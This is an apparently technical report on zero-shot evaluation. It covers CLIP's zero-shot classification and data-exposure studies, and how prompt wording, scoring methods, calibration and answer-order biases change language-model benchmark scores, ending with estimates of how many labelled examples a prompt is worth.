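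CLIP's zero-shot classifier mostly scored 10 to 25 points lower than a linear probe trained on CLIP's own features. Both are linear classifiers, so the accuracy of a probe trained with plenty of labels is roughly the highest that any wording of the class names could reach. The zero-shot classifier came within 3 points of the probe on only five datasets, and both classifiers scored above 90% on all five.

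Across the datasets, CLIP's zero-shot and probe scores had a correlation of 0.82. Radford and colleagues take this as a sign that CLIP connects its representation to tasks fairly consistently. But some datasets are easier than others for almost any classifier, which would produce a correlation anyway. The correlation is also across datasets for one model, so it doesn't show that zero-shot tests and probes would rank different models in the same order.

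CLIP was weak on satellite images, traffic signs, counting objects, estimating the distance to the nearest car and detecting tumours in lymph node tissue. Radford and colleagues note that people without special training can count objects and recognise traffic signs, so CLIP had much room to improve. They were less sure that a zero-shot tumour test is meaningful, since almost nobody could do that task without seeing examples. CLIP scored 88% on handwritten digits, less than logistic regression on the raw pixels. A search of its training data found almost no similar images.

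CLIP's zero-shot scores may be somewhat too high, because Radford and colleagues repeatedly checked their models on full validation sets during development. These sets often contain thousands of labelled examples, which nobody would have in a true zero-shot situation.

### How much the wording matters

The text encoder computes the classifier's weights from a sentence, so changing the sentence changes the classifier. A bare class name often works poorly because it can be ambiguous. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and "boxer" means a dog in a dataset of pets but could also mean an athlete. Captions are also rarely a single word. The released versions of a flower dataset and a German traffic-sign dataset didn't include class names at all, only numbers.

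Putting each class name into "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points. Radford and colleagues then wrote 80 templates, including "A photo of a big {label}" and "A photo of a small {label}", and averaged the text vectors for each class, which added another 3.5 points. Each class still has only one weight vector, so classifying a photograph takes no more computation than before. On specialised datasets, it also helped to specify the kind of object or image, with phrases such as "a type of pet" or "a satellite photo of".

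Better prompt templates and averaging added almost 5 points across 36 datasets, about as much as using four times the computation. But CLIP's published scores already used averaging on most datasets, so a lack of these improvements can't explain why it scored 10 to 25 points below a probe trained on its own features.

Like the template, the list of classes affects how CLIP classifies an image. OpenAI gave CLIP photographs of faces and a list of labels that included "criminal" and "animal". CLIP assigned about 32.3% of the people aged 20 or under to an offensive category such as these. After OpenAI added "child" to the list, the figure fell to about 8.7% with the same photographs and encoders.

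### Had the model already seen the classes?

CLIP's zero-shot scores don't depend much on copies of test images in its training data. Radford and colleagues searched for duplicates of the images in 35 test datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%. They estimated that the duplicates raised accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on any dataset. However, the training data can still contain thousands of other photographs of a class in the test, such as purple finches.

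Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured this wider kind of exposure. They listed 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets and counted how often each occurred in five pretraining datasets. An image counted only if its caption contained the concept and an image-tagging model also detected it. In all ten CLIP models they tested, accuracy on a concept rose roughly in line with the logarithm of its count:

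accuracy ≈ a + b·log₁₀(count).

Every tenfold increase in examples therefore adds the same number of points, b. If going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds 10 points, the next 10 points take 9,000 more examples, and the 10 after that take 90,000 more.

The trend persisted after Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test sets. It also appeared in models trained only on synthetic images and captions, with a different mix of concepts. That makes it less likely that concepts that are rare on the web just happen to be harder to recognise. They also collected photographs of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog and the tropical kingbird. On these, 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, with smaller gaps for the more powerful models. Difficulty may explain part of this result, because some of the concepts, including species of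 snakes and birds, would be hard to tell apart even with plenty of examples.

This makes a high zero-shot score poor evidence that a model can recognise kinds of things it has never seen. It doesn't contradict Radford and colleagues, who used "zero-shot" to mean only that CLIP hadn't trained on the test dataset.

In *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025) tried to test CLIP as if it had never seen the classes in a test dataset. They weakened the weights that mattered most for those classes and least for other images. Average zero-shot accuracy over seven datasets fell to 0.035%. That is lower than the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, so the procedure must have done more than remove the model's knowledge of the classes. The result therefore doesn't show how much of CLIP's original accuracy came from exposure to them.

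Retraining CLIP on filtered data gives better evidence about whether its accuracy depends on test images resembling training images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) started with about 200 million captioned web images plus ImageNet's training set. For each of six test sets, they removed every web image that resembled a test image more closely than any ImageNet training image did, then trained CLIP again from scratch. Removing 8.3 million images lowered accuracy on a test set of sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. Accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of objects, fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. The other four scores changed by less than 1% of their value. A model trained on ImageNet alone, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would be expected to get only about 14%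 of the sketches right, so close matches between training and test images can't be the main reason for CLIP's success.

Some of the same researchers later found a gap in this argument. The filtered training data still contained at least 11 million drawings, paintings and other renditions, though none closely matched the test images. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) labelled thousands of images by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions. They then trained one CLIP model on 57 million photographs and another on 57 million images drawn at random from the web collection. The two models did about equally well on photographs. On test sets of renditions, the model trained only on photographs averaged 17.8%, while the other averaged 39.6%. Replacing 13 million of the photographs with renditions raised the first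 model's score to 40.8%.

The two experiments are compatible. CLIP needs to have seen many sketches, but they needn't be near-copies of the test sketches. This weakens OpenAI's argument that zero-shot scores are more representative of real use, because a sketch dataset and ImageNet-R were two of the seven extra datasets OpenAI used. The model trained only on photographs still recognised some renditions, so a little of the ability carries over from photographs.

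Studies of how CLIP handles combinations of objects reach more mixed conclusions. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested models on matching photographs with captions. They selected cases in which each object occurred in the pretraining data but the full combination never did. The models did nearly as well as on familiar combinations, and the average frequency of the individual objects predicted their success. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found a larger effect of combinations. They scored each pair of words a and b by

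PMI(a, b) = log( p(a, b) / (p(a)·p(b)) ),

which is high when two words share captions more often than their separate frequencies would predict. On 200,000 synthetic images, CLIP identified the main object 14 points less often in the pairs with the lowest 5% of scores than in those with the highest 5%.

An image generator may draw unusual pairs less clearly, which could account for some of this, but Qu and Xie still found a 10-point difference when they pasted small pictures of other objects into real ImageNet photographs. The two studies also used different tasks. Wiedemer and colleagues counted a match as correct if it was among the model's top ten, while Qu and Xie asked the model to name one object with another in view. CLIP may recognise both objects in an unusual pair well enough to find the right caption, yet still be more likely to name the wrong object.

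### Newer models and unfamiliar subjects

Zero-shot accuracy has risen considerably since 2021, and PE-Core-L averaged 83.8% in the 2026 comparison by Bensaid and colleagues. But averages over well-known datasets are a poor guide to accuracy on less common subjects. In *Underrepresented in Foundation Model Pretraining Data?*, Vorster, Maniparambil and colleagues (2026) propose a way to estimate zero-shot accuracy on a new subject from one labelled image per class. Their estimates were typically off by about 10 points on five datasets. They checked the estimates against the measured accuracy of an older public CLIP model trained on 400 million web images. The model scored 91.7% on CIFAR-10, but only 39.8% on telling healthy bean leaves from diseased ones, where guessing among the three classes would get 33.3%. Plant diseases may be hard to diagnose however many examples a model has seen, so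 food is a closer comparison. The same model scored 83.8% on a dataset of 101 dishes such as pizza and sushi, but 38.2% on one with only six African dishes.

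## How are language models tested by prompting?

To test a language model by prompting, an evaluator has to choose the wording of the prompt, any solved examples in it, and a rule for turning the model's predictions into an answer. Each of these choices can change a score by ten percentage points or more.

### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

OpenAI designed its first GPT model, released in 2018, for fine-tuning, which produced the model's main results, including the best published scores on 9 of 12 datasets. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues used zero-shot tests only as part of their analysis, to study why pretraining on books helped with other tasks. They suspected that a network learns to do many tasks because this helps it predict text. To check, they got answers from the model before any fine-tuning. For film reviews, they added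 the word "very" to the end of the review and compared the model's probabilities for "positive" and "negative". For exam questions about a passage, they picked the answer with the highest average log-probability per token. The model's scores on these tests rose steadily during pretraining, which fits their hypothesis.

Zero-shot tests became the main evaluation with GPT-2 in 2019. A system that performs many tasks has to model p(output | input, task). In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues argued that ordinary text can specify the task. Some web pages give a French phrase followed by its English translation, so learning to predict such pages well should teach a model some translation. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and trained on about 8 million web pages. On CoQA, a reading test, it scored 55 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers.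 This equalled or beat three of four baseline systems, which had trained on more than 127,000 question-answer pairs, but the best fine-tuned system was close to the human score of 89. GPT-2 also wrote summaries when "TL;DR:" followed a news article. Removing this hint lowered the summary score by 6.4 points, but even with it, the summaries barely scored higher than three random sentences from the article.

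OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) used "zero-shot" broadly, for any test on a task whose data the model hadn't trained on. Some of GPT-2's zero-shot tests therefore had solved examples in the prompt, such as pairs of English and French sentences, and this report counts them as in-context tests. Even with examples, GPT-2 correctly answered only 4.1% of the factual questions in the Natural Questions dataset.

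Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, separately with no solved examples, with one, and with several. They didn't fine-tune GPT-3 but compared it with published results for fine-tuned models, including BERT-Large and Google's T5-11B, which has 11 billion weights. In the table, TriviaQA and Natural Questions test factual knowledge without giving the model any documents to consult. SuperGLUE is a collection of eight language tasks, including WiC, in which the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

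| Test | GPT-3, no examples | One example | Several examples | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 50.1 (T5-11B) |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 34.5 (T5-11B) |
| SuperGLUE average | – | – | 71.8 | 69.0 (BERT-Large), 89.0 (best) |
| WiC | – | – | 49.4 | 69.6 (BERT-Large), 76.1 (best) |

GPT-3 had about 16 times as many weights as T5-11B, so its lead on TriviaQA doesn't show that prompting is better than fine-tuning. The SuperGLUE result is striking because GPT-3 was given only 32 examples per task, while BERT-Large had trained on 125,000 in total. On WiC, GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings, and none worked well. The model may have lacked the ability, or they may not have found the right prompt.

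The in-context scores also depended on labels beyond those in the prompts. Where a separate development set existed, Brown and colleagues used it to compare prompts with different numbers of examples, then used the best number for the test.

### Instruction tuning

GPT-3 often did much worse without examples than with them. One possible reason is that a bare instruction doesn't look much like pretraining text. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a model with 137 billion weights on 62 datasets rewritten as instructions, with ten templates for each dataset. They sorted the datasets into twelve types of task and, before testing the model on one type, left all datasets of that type out of the training.

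The resulting model, FLAN, beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when prompted with the template that did best on labelled development examples. But the method lowered scores on new tasks for models with 8 billion weights or fewer. It also did little for tasks that already look like ordinary text, such as finishing a sentence, where FLAN beat the original model on only three of seven datasets.

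Most language models that people now prompt have had some form of instruction tuning, so even their zero-shot scores come from models already trained on labelled examples, though usually of other tasks. A model without this tuning may score low only because it doesn't follow instructions well.

### Patterns and verbalizers

A prompt for classification has two parts, which Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, call the pattern and the verbalizer. The pattern P turns an input x into a text with a blank. The verbalizer v assigns each class a word that could fill the blank. For restaurant reviews with one to five stars, one of their patterns adds "All in all, it was ___." to the review. The verbalizer assigns the five ratings the words "terrible", "bad", "okay", "good" and "great". If M(w | P(x)) is the model's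 score for word w in the blank, the probability of class l is

q(l | x) = exp(M(v(l) | P(x))) / Σ_l′ exp(M(v(l′) | P(x))).

Only the probabilities of the five chosen words are compared, so the result doesn't change if the model gives a higher probability to another word, such as "delicious". Schick and Schütze used RoBERTa, which can fill a blank anywhere in a text. GPT-3 processes text only from left to right, so its blank has to come at the end.

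The choice of pattern can greatly affect accuracy. Without any training on the task, RoBERTa sorted news articles into four topics with an average accuracy of 69.5% across patterns, and 79.4% with the best one. Finding the best pattern requires labelled examples, so the second figure isn't strictly zero-shot. Evaluators can also keep the pattern and verbalizer and fine-tune the weights, as in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (Le Scao and Rush, 2021), but the test is then a form of fine-tuning.

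### One question, three ways to score it

Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions whose options change from question to question, so a fixed verbalizer won't work. Evaluators commonly score these questions in three ways. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) discusses a question that shows how the three methods differ: "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle.

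Cloze scoring gives the model the question without the options and computes how likely the model is to continue with each one. For a prompt x and an option y made up of n tokens, this probability is

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(y_n | x, y₁, …, y_(n−1)).

A longer option's probability is the product of more numbers below 1, so it tends to be lower. Evaluators often correct for this by averaging the log-probabilities of the option's tokens, which gives the same ranking as taking the nth root of P(y | x), where n is the number of tokens. Another correction divides P(y | x) by the probability of the same words after a generic phrase such as "the answer is:". This ratio measures how much more likely the question makes the option, so an option isn't ranked low merely because its wording is rare.

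Lettered scoring puts all the options in the prompt, labelled A to D, and compares the model's probabilities for the four letters. In free generation, the model writes an answer, and a person or program marks it.

The table applies the first two methods to the bath question, with invented probabilities. "Coffee cup" and "whirlpool bath" have two tokens each, and the other options have one.

| Option | Probability of the text | Corrected for length | Divided by probability after a generic phrase | Probability of the letter |
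|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Coffee cup | 0.02% | 1.4% | 0.5 | 42% |
| B. Whirlpool bath | 0.05% | 2.2% | 50 | 33% |
| C. Cup | 0.20% | 0.2% | 0.5 | 17% |
| D. Puddle | 0.10% | 0.1% | 2 | 8% |

Plain cloze scoring picks the cup, and both corrected versions pick the whirlpool bath. Lettered scoring picks the coffee cup. In free generation, without the list of options, the model might write "a bathtub". An exact-match program would mark this wrong, though a person would probably accept it.

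Real models show similar disagreements. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested Qwen3 models on 1,200 YES-or-NO logic problems. When the researchers compared only the scores of these two tokens, the model with 8 billion weights got 94.3% right and the one with 4 billion got 92.3%. In free generation, the smaller model led by 93.2% to 84.8%, mainly because 113 of the larger model's responses contained neither word and the researchers counted them as wrong. Such failures may matter to a user who needs a YES or NO, but they are poor evidence about the model's grasp of logic.

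### A prompted answer as a linear readout

When a model chooses between two tokens, its prompted answer has the same mathematical form as a linear probe. A language model ends by computing a final hidden state h(x), the vector at the last position of the prompt x. The unembedding, its last matrix, has one row u_t for every token t. The score of a token, called its logit, is u_t·h(x), and its probability is

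p(t | x) = exp(u_t·h(x)) / Σ_s exp(u_s·h(x)).

The denominator is the same for all tokens, so it cancels when we compare "Yes" with "No":

log( p(Yes | x) / p(No | x) ) = (u_Yes − u_No)·h(x) = u·h(x) = m(x).

Villuri and colleagues call m(x) the margin. A model restricted to these two tokens answers "Yes" when m(x) is positive and "No" when it is negative. A linear probe on the same hidden state would compute w·h(x) + b, with w and b learned from labelled examples. For the margin, w is the difference u between two rows that the model already has, and b is 0.

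Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, with u_Yes = (1, 1) and u_No = (0, 2), so u = (1, −1). If a prompt produces h = (2, −1), the margin is 3, and the model assigns "Yes" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−3)), or about 95%. If a new wording of the same question produces h = (1, 2), the same u gives a margin of −1, and the answer becomes "No".

Rewording the question changes a language model's hidden state, so the prompt helps determine the features that the readout uses. The readout's weights stay the same as long as the answer tokens do. In zero-shot classification with CLIP, by contrast, rewording a class name changes the classifier's weights and leaves the photograph's vector the same. A low score for a language model may mean that the prompt produced a poor hidden state, that u points in the wrong direction for the task, or that 0 is the wrong threshold. The derivation covers a single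 choice between two tokens, not a long free answer, in which every token the model writes changes the input for the next.

### Order, labels and calibration

The order of the solved examples in a prompt can affect whether a model seems to understand a task. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, put four labelled film reviews into a prompt for a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights. Changing only the order of the reviews could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. Accuracy still varied widely with 16 examples, and adding an example sometimes lowered it. On a dataset with 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one.

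Zhao and colleagues traced the variation to the model's biases toward labels that were frequent in the prompt, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in pretraining. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the model labeled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. On the 14 topics, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the dataset contained equal numbers of both.

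These biases mostly shift the model's probabilities up or down together. With one prompt, the model labeled too many reviews positive, but moving the threshold for "positive" from 50% to 68% gave 94% accuracy. This replaces the margin condition m(x) > 0 with m(x) > log(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75. The model had ranked the reviews well, so only the offset b needed correcting.

Finding the best threshold normally takes labelled examples. Zhao and colleagues avoided the need for them with contextual calibration, which replaces the review with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model should give each label 50% for this input. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%, a margin of about 0.48. Calibration divides each label's probability by its probability for the content-free input. With two labels, this is equivalent to subtracting 0.48 from every margin. In their tests,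 the method raised average accuracy by up to 30 points.

Newer small models still have this problem, and calibration doesn't always fix it. Villuri and colleagues varied the phrasing, answer words and option order of their logic problems for five models from three families. They measured the offset of the average margin from zero, in standard deviations. Across 90 prompt set-ups with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as this offset grew (rank correlation −0.93), while the models' ability to rank valid conclusions above invalid ones changed much less. For the smallest model, which answered YES to everything, adding four solved examples moved the average margin from 4.6 standard deviations above zero to almost exactly zero. Calibration with empty inputs raised its accuracy only from 50% to 55.9%, partly because different empty inputs gave very different estimates of the offset.

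Changing the threshold can't correct every prompt. When "B" stood for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, some models' margins reversed. In one set-up, the 4-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.03, meaning that a random valid conclusion outscored a random invalid one only 3% of the time. The model separated the two classes almost perfectly but attached the wrong letter to each. These models have at most 8 billion parameters, and the logic problems are artificial, so the results are weak evidence about the largest models of 2026.

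### Competition between wordings

Cloze scoring can underrate a correct answer, even when the prompt includes solved examples. This happens because a model spreads its probability over every possible answer, including different ways to say the same thing. In the bath question, "bathtub" and "a bathtub" take probability away from "whirlpool bath", although all three are reasonable answers. In an example from Holtzman and colleagues, GPT-3 is asked for the most populous nation in North America. It ranks "USA" above "Canada", but ranks "Canada" first if the evaluator replaces "USA" with "U.S. of A."

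They compared the three versions of cloze scoring on many datasets. These are zero-shot accuracies for the largest GPT-3 on three of them:

| Dataset | Plain probability | Corrected for length | Divided by probability after a generic phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

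Each method scores highest once, and the gaps are between 10 and 25 points. Published scores can therefore depend on which method the evaluator chose for each dataset. Brown and colleagues corrected for length on most tasks but used the division on three datasets, including OpenBookQA, because it scored better on development examples.

Holtzman and colleagues also scored the options without showing the model the question. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters got 62.2% this way and 58.5% when it could read the passage and question, so a score in that range is not evidence that the model understood the passage.

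### Letters and positions

Listing the allowed answers in the prompt avoids most of the competition for probability between different wordings of the same answer. Wei and colleagues did this for FLAN. But if the model answers with a letter, its bias toward certain letters can affect the score.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested how the position of the correct answer affects scores on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. A Llama model with 30 billion weights got 53.1% right with the options in their original order. Moving every correct answer to A raised its score to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was biased toward other letters, and its score varied between 60.9% and 74.2%. Which model scored higher depended on the position of the correct answers.

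The model might favour the letter A itself or whichever option comes first. To tell these apart, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that the first option might be labelled C. GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias hardly changed, but it nearly disappeared when they removed the letters, which suggests that the letters were mainly responsible. Some other models kept a clear preference for certain positions. Removing the letters isn't a good general solution, because it usually lowers accuracy. Without them, an evaluator who has access to the model's probabilities has to go back to comparing those of the options' texts.

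Zheng and colleagues instead estimate the bias and divide it out. They assume that a letter's probability is proportional to the model's bias toward that letter times the probability the model would give the option next to it without the bias. In the bath question, suppose the biases toward A, B, C and D are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and the unbiased probabilities are 0.4 for the whirlpool bath and 0.2 for each of the other options. The products are 0.10, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02, which give the 42%, 33%, 17% and 8% in the earlier table. If the whirlpool bath swaps places with the coffee cup, moving from B to A, it gets 67%, the highest probability of the four. Moving the options through all the positions on about 5% of the questions is enough to estimate the biases, and requires no labels.

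Most studies of option order looked only at the first token of the answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared first tokens with the full answers that instruction-tuned models write, and found the full answers more robust. This is a reason to prefer free generation for such models, even though full answers take more work to mark.

### Layout, and asking in words

Even changes to a prompt that no human reader would care about can affect a model's score. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) took prompts with solved examples and varied only their layout, such as spacing, separators and capitalization. This changed the accuracy of a Llama 2 model by up to 76 points. Larger models and instruction-tuned models were also sensitive. A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another, so using the same prompt for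 every model doesn't make a comparison fair. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores over many plausible layouts.

An evaluator may also get a different result by asking the model a question than by reading its probabilities. To test a model's knowledge of grammar, for instance, an evaluator can compare the probabilities it gives to a correct and an incorrect sentence, or ask it which sentence is better. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting Is Not a Substitute for Probability Measurements in Large Language Models*, found that the probabilities generally gave better results. They argue that a model that answers the question wrongly may still have the knowledge, since answering also requires the ability to judge sentences on request. Later instruction tuning may have narrowed this gap, but evaluators can't always check, because some commercial models return only text. Zheng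 and colleagues, for example, had no access to GPT-3.5 Turbo's probabilities.

### Training on the test task

Two models' scores on the same prompt may not be comparable, because one model may have been trained on that kind of task. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) distinguishes this from training on leaked test questions. A developer who adds multiple-choice exam questions to the training data isn't cheating, even if the model will later be tested on MMLU, but the higher score may partly reflect familiarity with the format.

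Their remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same task-related data before comparing them. On MMLU and a benchmark of school mathematics, newer models had done better than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. After the extra fine-tuning, their advantage largely disappeared. Wei and colleagues had tried to prevent the problem by leaving whole types of task out of FLAN's training, but an outside evaluator can't do that with a finished model. Fine-tuning every model is also hard when the weights are private, as they are for many of the strongest models in 2026. And it gives up the main attraction of prompting, which was to test a model without training it.

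### From single answers to long tasks

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which changes what a prompted score measures. When Villuri and colleagues let their smallest model reason for up to 2,048 tokens, it got 90.2% of the logic problems right, compared with 81.4% after four solved examples. The examples mostly moved the threshold. The reasoning probably added new computation, since each token the model writes becomes part of its input and the final answer therefore depends on a long series of hidden states.

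Evaluators now also let models use tools, such as programs for running code, on tasks that would take a person many hours. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026) reported lengths of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. A model working on such a task generates thousands of tokens, reads the results of its actions and can correct mistakes. Its success depends on the tools and the time limit as well as on its weights, so evaluators can't trace a failure to the features of any one layer.

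## How many labelled examples is a prompt worth?

One way to measure a prompt's value is to count the labelled examples a trained classifier needs to match its performance. For CLIP, the number is typically about five per class, but it varies enormously between datasets. For language models, some of a prompt's apparent value comes from something other than its wording.

### Class names counted in photographs

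CLIP's developers compared its zero-shot classifier with linear probes trained on the same features, using 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 labelled examples per class ("shots") on 20 datasets. On average, the zero-shot classifier did as well as the four-shot probe. It also roughly matched the best 16-shot probe trained on features from the other public models they tested.

They then estimated the break-even point for each dataset by interpolating between measured scores, with the number of shots on a logarithmic scale. In the averages that Bensaid and colleagues list for a mid-sized CLIP, for example, the zero-shot score is 65.1%, and a probe gets 58.0% with two shots and 68.0% with four. Since 65.1 lies 71% of the way from 58.0 to 68.0, this method gives a break-even point of 2 × 2^0.71, or about 3.3 shots.

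The estimates for individual datasets ranged from less than 1 shot to 184. The median was 5.4, but the mean was 20.8 because about a fifth of the datasets needed many labels. On ImageNet, the class names were worth 16 shots. On flower species and satellite images, a single labelled image per class worked better than the class names.

A high count can come from a good zero-shot classifier or from a probe that learns slowly, either because the features suit the task badly or the evaluator tuned the probe poorly.

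Switching from names to one photograph per class usually makes CLIP less accurate. In the averages above, accuracy drops from 65.1% to 45.8%. But when CLIP's developers asked five people to sort photographs of cats and dogs into 37 breeds, their average accuracy rose from 54% to 76% after they saw one example of each breed. The people could combine the example with what they already knew, whereas a one-shot probe doesn't use the breed's name.

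### Why one photograph isn't enough

A photograph can show many things without indicating which one is the class. *Multimodality Helps Unimodality* (Lin, Yu et al., 2023) gives the example of a golden retriever wearing a hat. A learner given only this picture can't tell whether the task is to find dogs, golden retrievers or hats.

The same problem affects the finches. Suppose the only training photographs are of a purple finch at a feeder, with features z_p, and a house finch on a branch, with features z_h. An ordinary regularised probe then has weights proportional to z_p − z_h. This difference includes the feeder and the branch as well as the plumage, so the probe may classify a house finch at a feeder as a purple finch. With more photographs, such differences in background tend to average out. The words "purple finch" avoid much of the problem because CLIP learned them from captions of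 many photographs with different backgrounds.

Lin and colleagues added each class name's text vector to the probe's training set, as if it were another photograph. This approach treats zero-shot classification as one-shot learning from text. They found that training on a name and one photograph often worked better than training on two photographs.

### A prompt's worth in fine-tuning

For language models, Le Scao and Rush compared two ways of fine-tuning roberta-large, a model with 355 million weights. One put a new classifier, called a head, on top of the model. The other kept the model's own word prediction and turned each task into a fill-in-the-blank prompt. Both methods used labelled examples, and Le Scao and Rush measured how many more the first method needed to match the accuracy of the second.

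They started with 10 examples and increased the number in steps up to the full dataset, with four runs at every step and 1,892 runs in total. Let N_head(a) and N_prompt(a) be the numbers of examples that the two methods need to reach accuracy a. The prompt's average advantage is

1/(a₂ − a₁) · ∫ [N_head(a) − N_prompt(a)] da,

where the integral runs over the range of accuracies, from a₁ to a₂, that both methods reach. This is the area between the two learning curves divided by the height of the range. Suppose the prompt needs 100 examples to reach 70% and 500 to reach 80%, while the head needs 300 and 1,500. If both curves are straight lines, the gap grows from 200 examples to 1,000, and the average advantage is 600.

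The table shows results for five tasks and their spread across runs. In MNLI, RTE and CB, the model judges whether one text follows from another. BoolQ and WiC are the yes-or-no and word-meaning tasks from the previous section. The last two columns come from a control experiment.

| Task | Prompt compared with head | Prompt compared with first-name answers | First-name answers compared with head |
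|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 3,506 ± 536 | 150 ± 252 | 3,355 ± 612 |
| BoolQ | 752 ± 46 | 299 ± 81 | 453 ± 90 |
| RTE | 282 ± 34 | 404 ± 68 | −122 ± 62 |
| CB | 90 ± 2 | 78 ± 2 | 12 ± 1 |
| WiC | −424 ± 74 | −354 ± 166 | −70 ± 160 |

These figures count examples across all classes, so 3,506 on MNLI, which has three classes, is about 1,170 shots per class. It is also less than 1% of MNLI's 392,702 training examples. On WiC, where GPT-3 did no better than guessing, the prompt made learning slower.

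Le Scao and Rush used the best of several prompts for each task, which slightly favours prompting, but the choice of prompt usually mattered less than the random variation between runs. As the previous section showed, wording has much larger effects when the weights stay frozen, so fine-tuning seems to make up for most of a prompt's defects.

### Does the value come from the words?

In the control experiment, Le Scao and Rush used a "null verbalizer", which replaces answer words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names. The model can learn to connect these names with the right answers only through training, so any advantage prompting still has over the head can't come from the meaning of the answer words.

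Nearly all of the advantage remained on MNLI, but most of it disappeared on CB, which has only 250 examples. On RTE, the first names did worse than the head. Meaningful answer words therefore help most when labels are scarce. With more data, the model can learn an arbitrary mapping and still benefit from the rest of the set-up.

Le Scao and Rush credit the remaining benefit to the text around the blank, but Logan, Balažević and colleagues (2021) removed that text too in *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters*. Their barest prompts had only the input and a blank, with random tokens as answers. With 16 shots for training, these prompts still beat a standard classifier head on three of eight datasets for RoBERTa and five for ALBERT. Some of the advantage must therefore come from reusing the pretrained layer that predicts missing words, instead of training a new layer from scratch as the standard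 method does.

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested whether the instructions have to make sense. They wrote more than 30 templates for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Some described the task, and others inserted an irrelevant sentence, such as one about boiling bonito flakes. Models learned just as fast with the irrelevant templates, and the choice of answer words mattered more. T0++, the model with the most instruction tuning, distinguished between good and bad instructions when it had no examples, so this result may not hold for current models. But the result means that the 3,500 examples on MNLI don't measure how much the model learned from reading a description of the task.

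### Other exchange rates

The count also depends on which models the evaluator compares. *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) tests small fine-tuned models against larger prompted ones, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3. The best fine-tuned model needed 30 to 40 labels in total to match the best zero-shot model on each of four tasks with 4 to 14 classes. That is about 3 to 10 labels per class, close to the typical figure for CLIP. It needed 350 labels for film-review sentiment and 4,250 for BoolQ, although both tasks have only two classes.

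Pecher and colleagues also asked how many labels a small model needs to beat a prompted model when the small model scores one standard deviation below its average and the prompted model scores one above its own. For film reviews, the number rose from 350 to 900. Prompted models did better on datasets that had been part of their training, which makes a prompt seem worth more labels than it would be on a new task.

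*Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) found that medium and large language models given no examples did about as well on tabular data as TabPFN-3 Plus, a model made for tables, given 16 labelled examples. Signs of memorised data appeared in only 2 of the 24 older datasets tested.

Instructions can also replace examples in training data. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on instructions for a procedure and found that one instruction could replace up to 100 examples of the procedure being carried out. The models still followed instructions more reliably when given them in the prompt.

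### A class name as extra photographs

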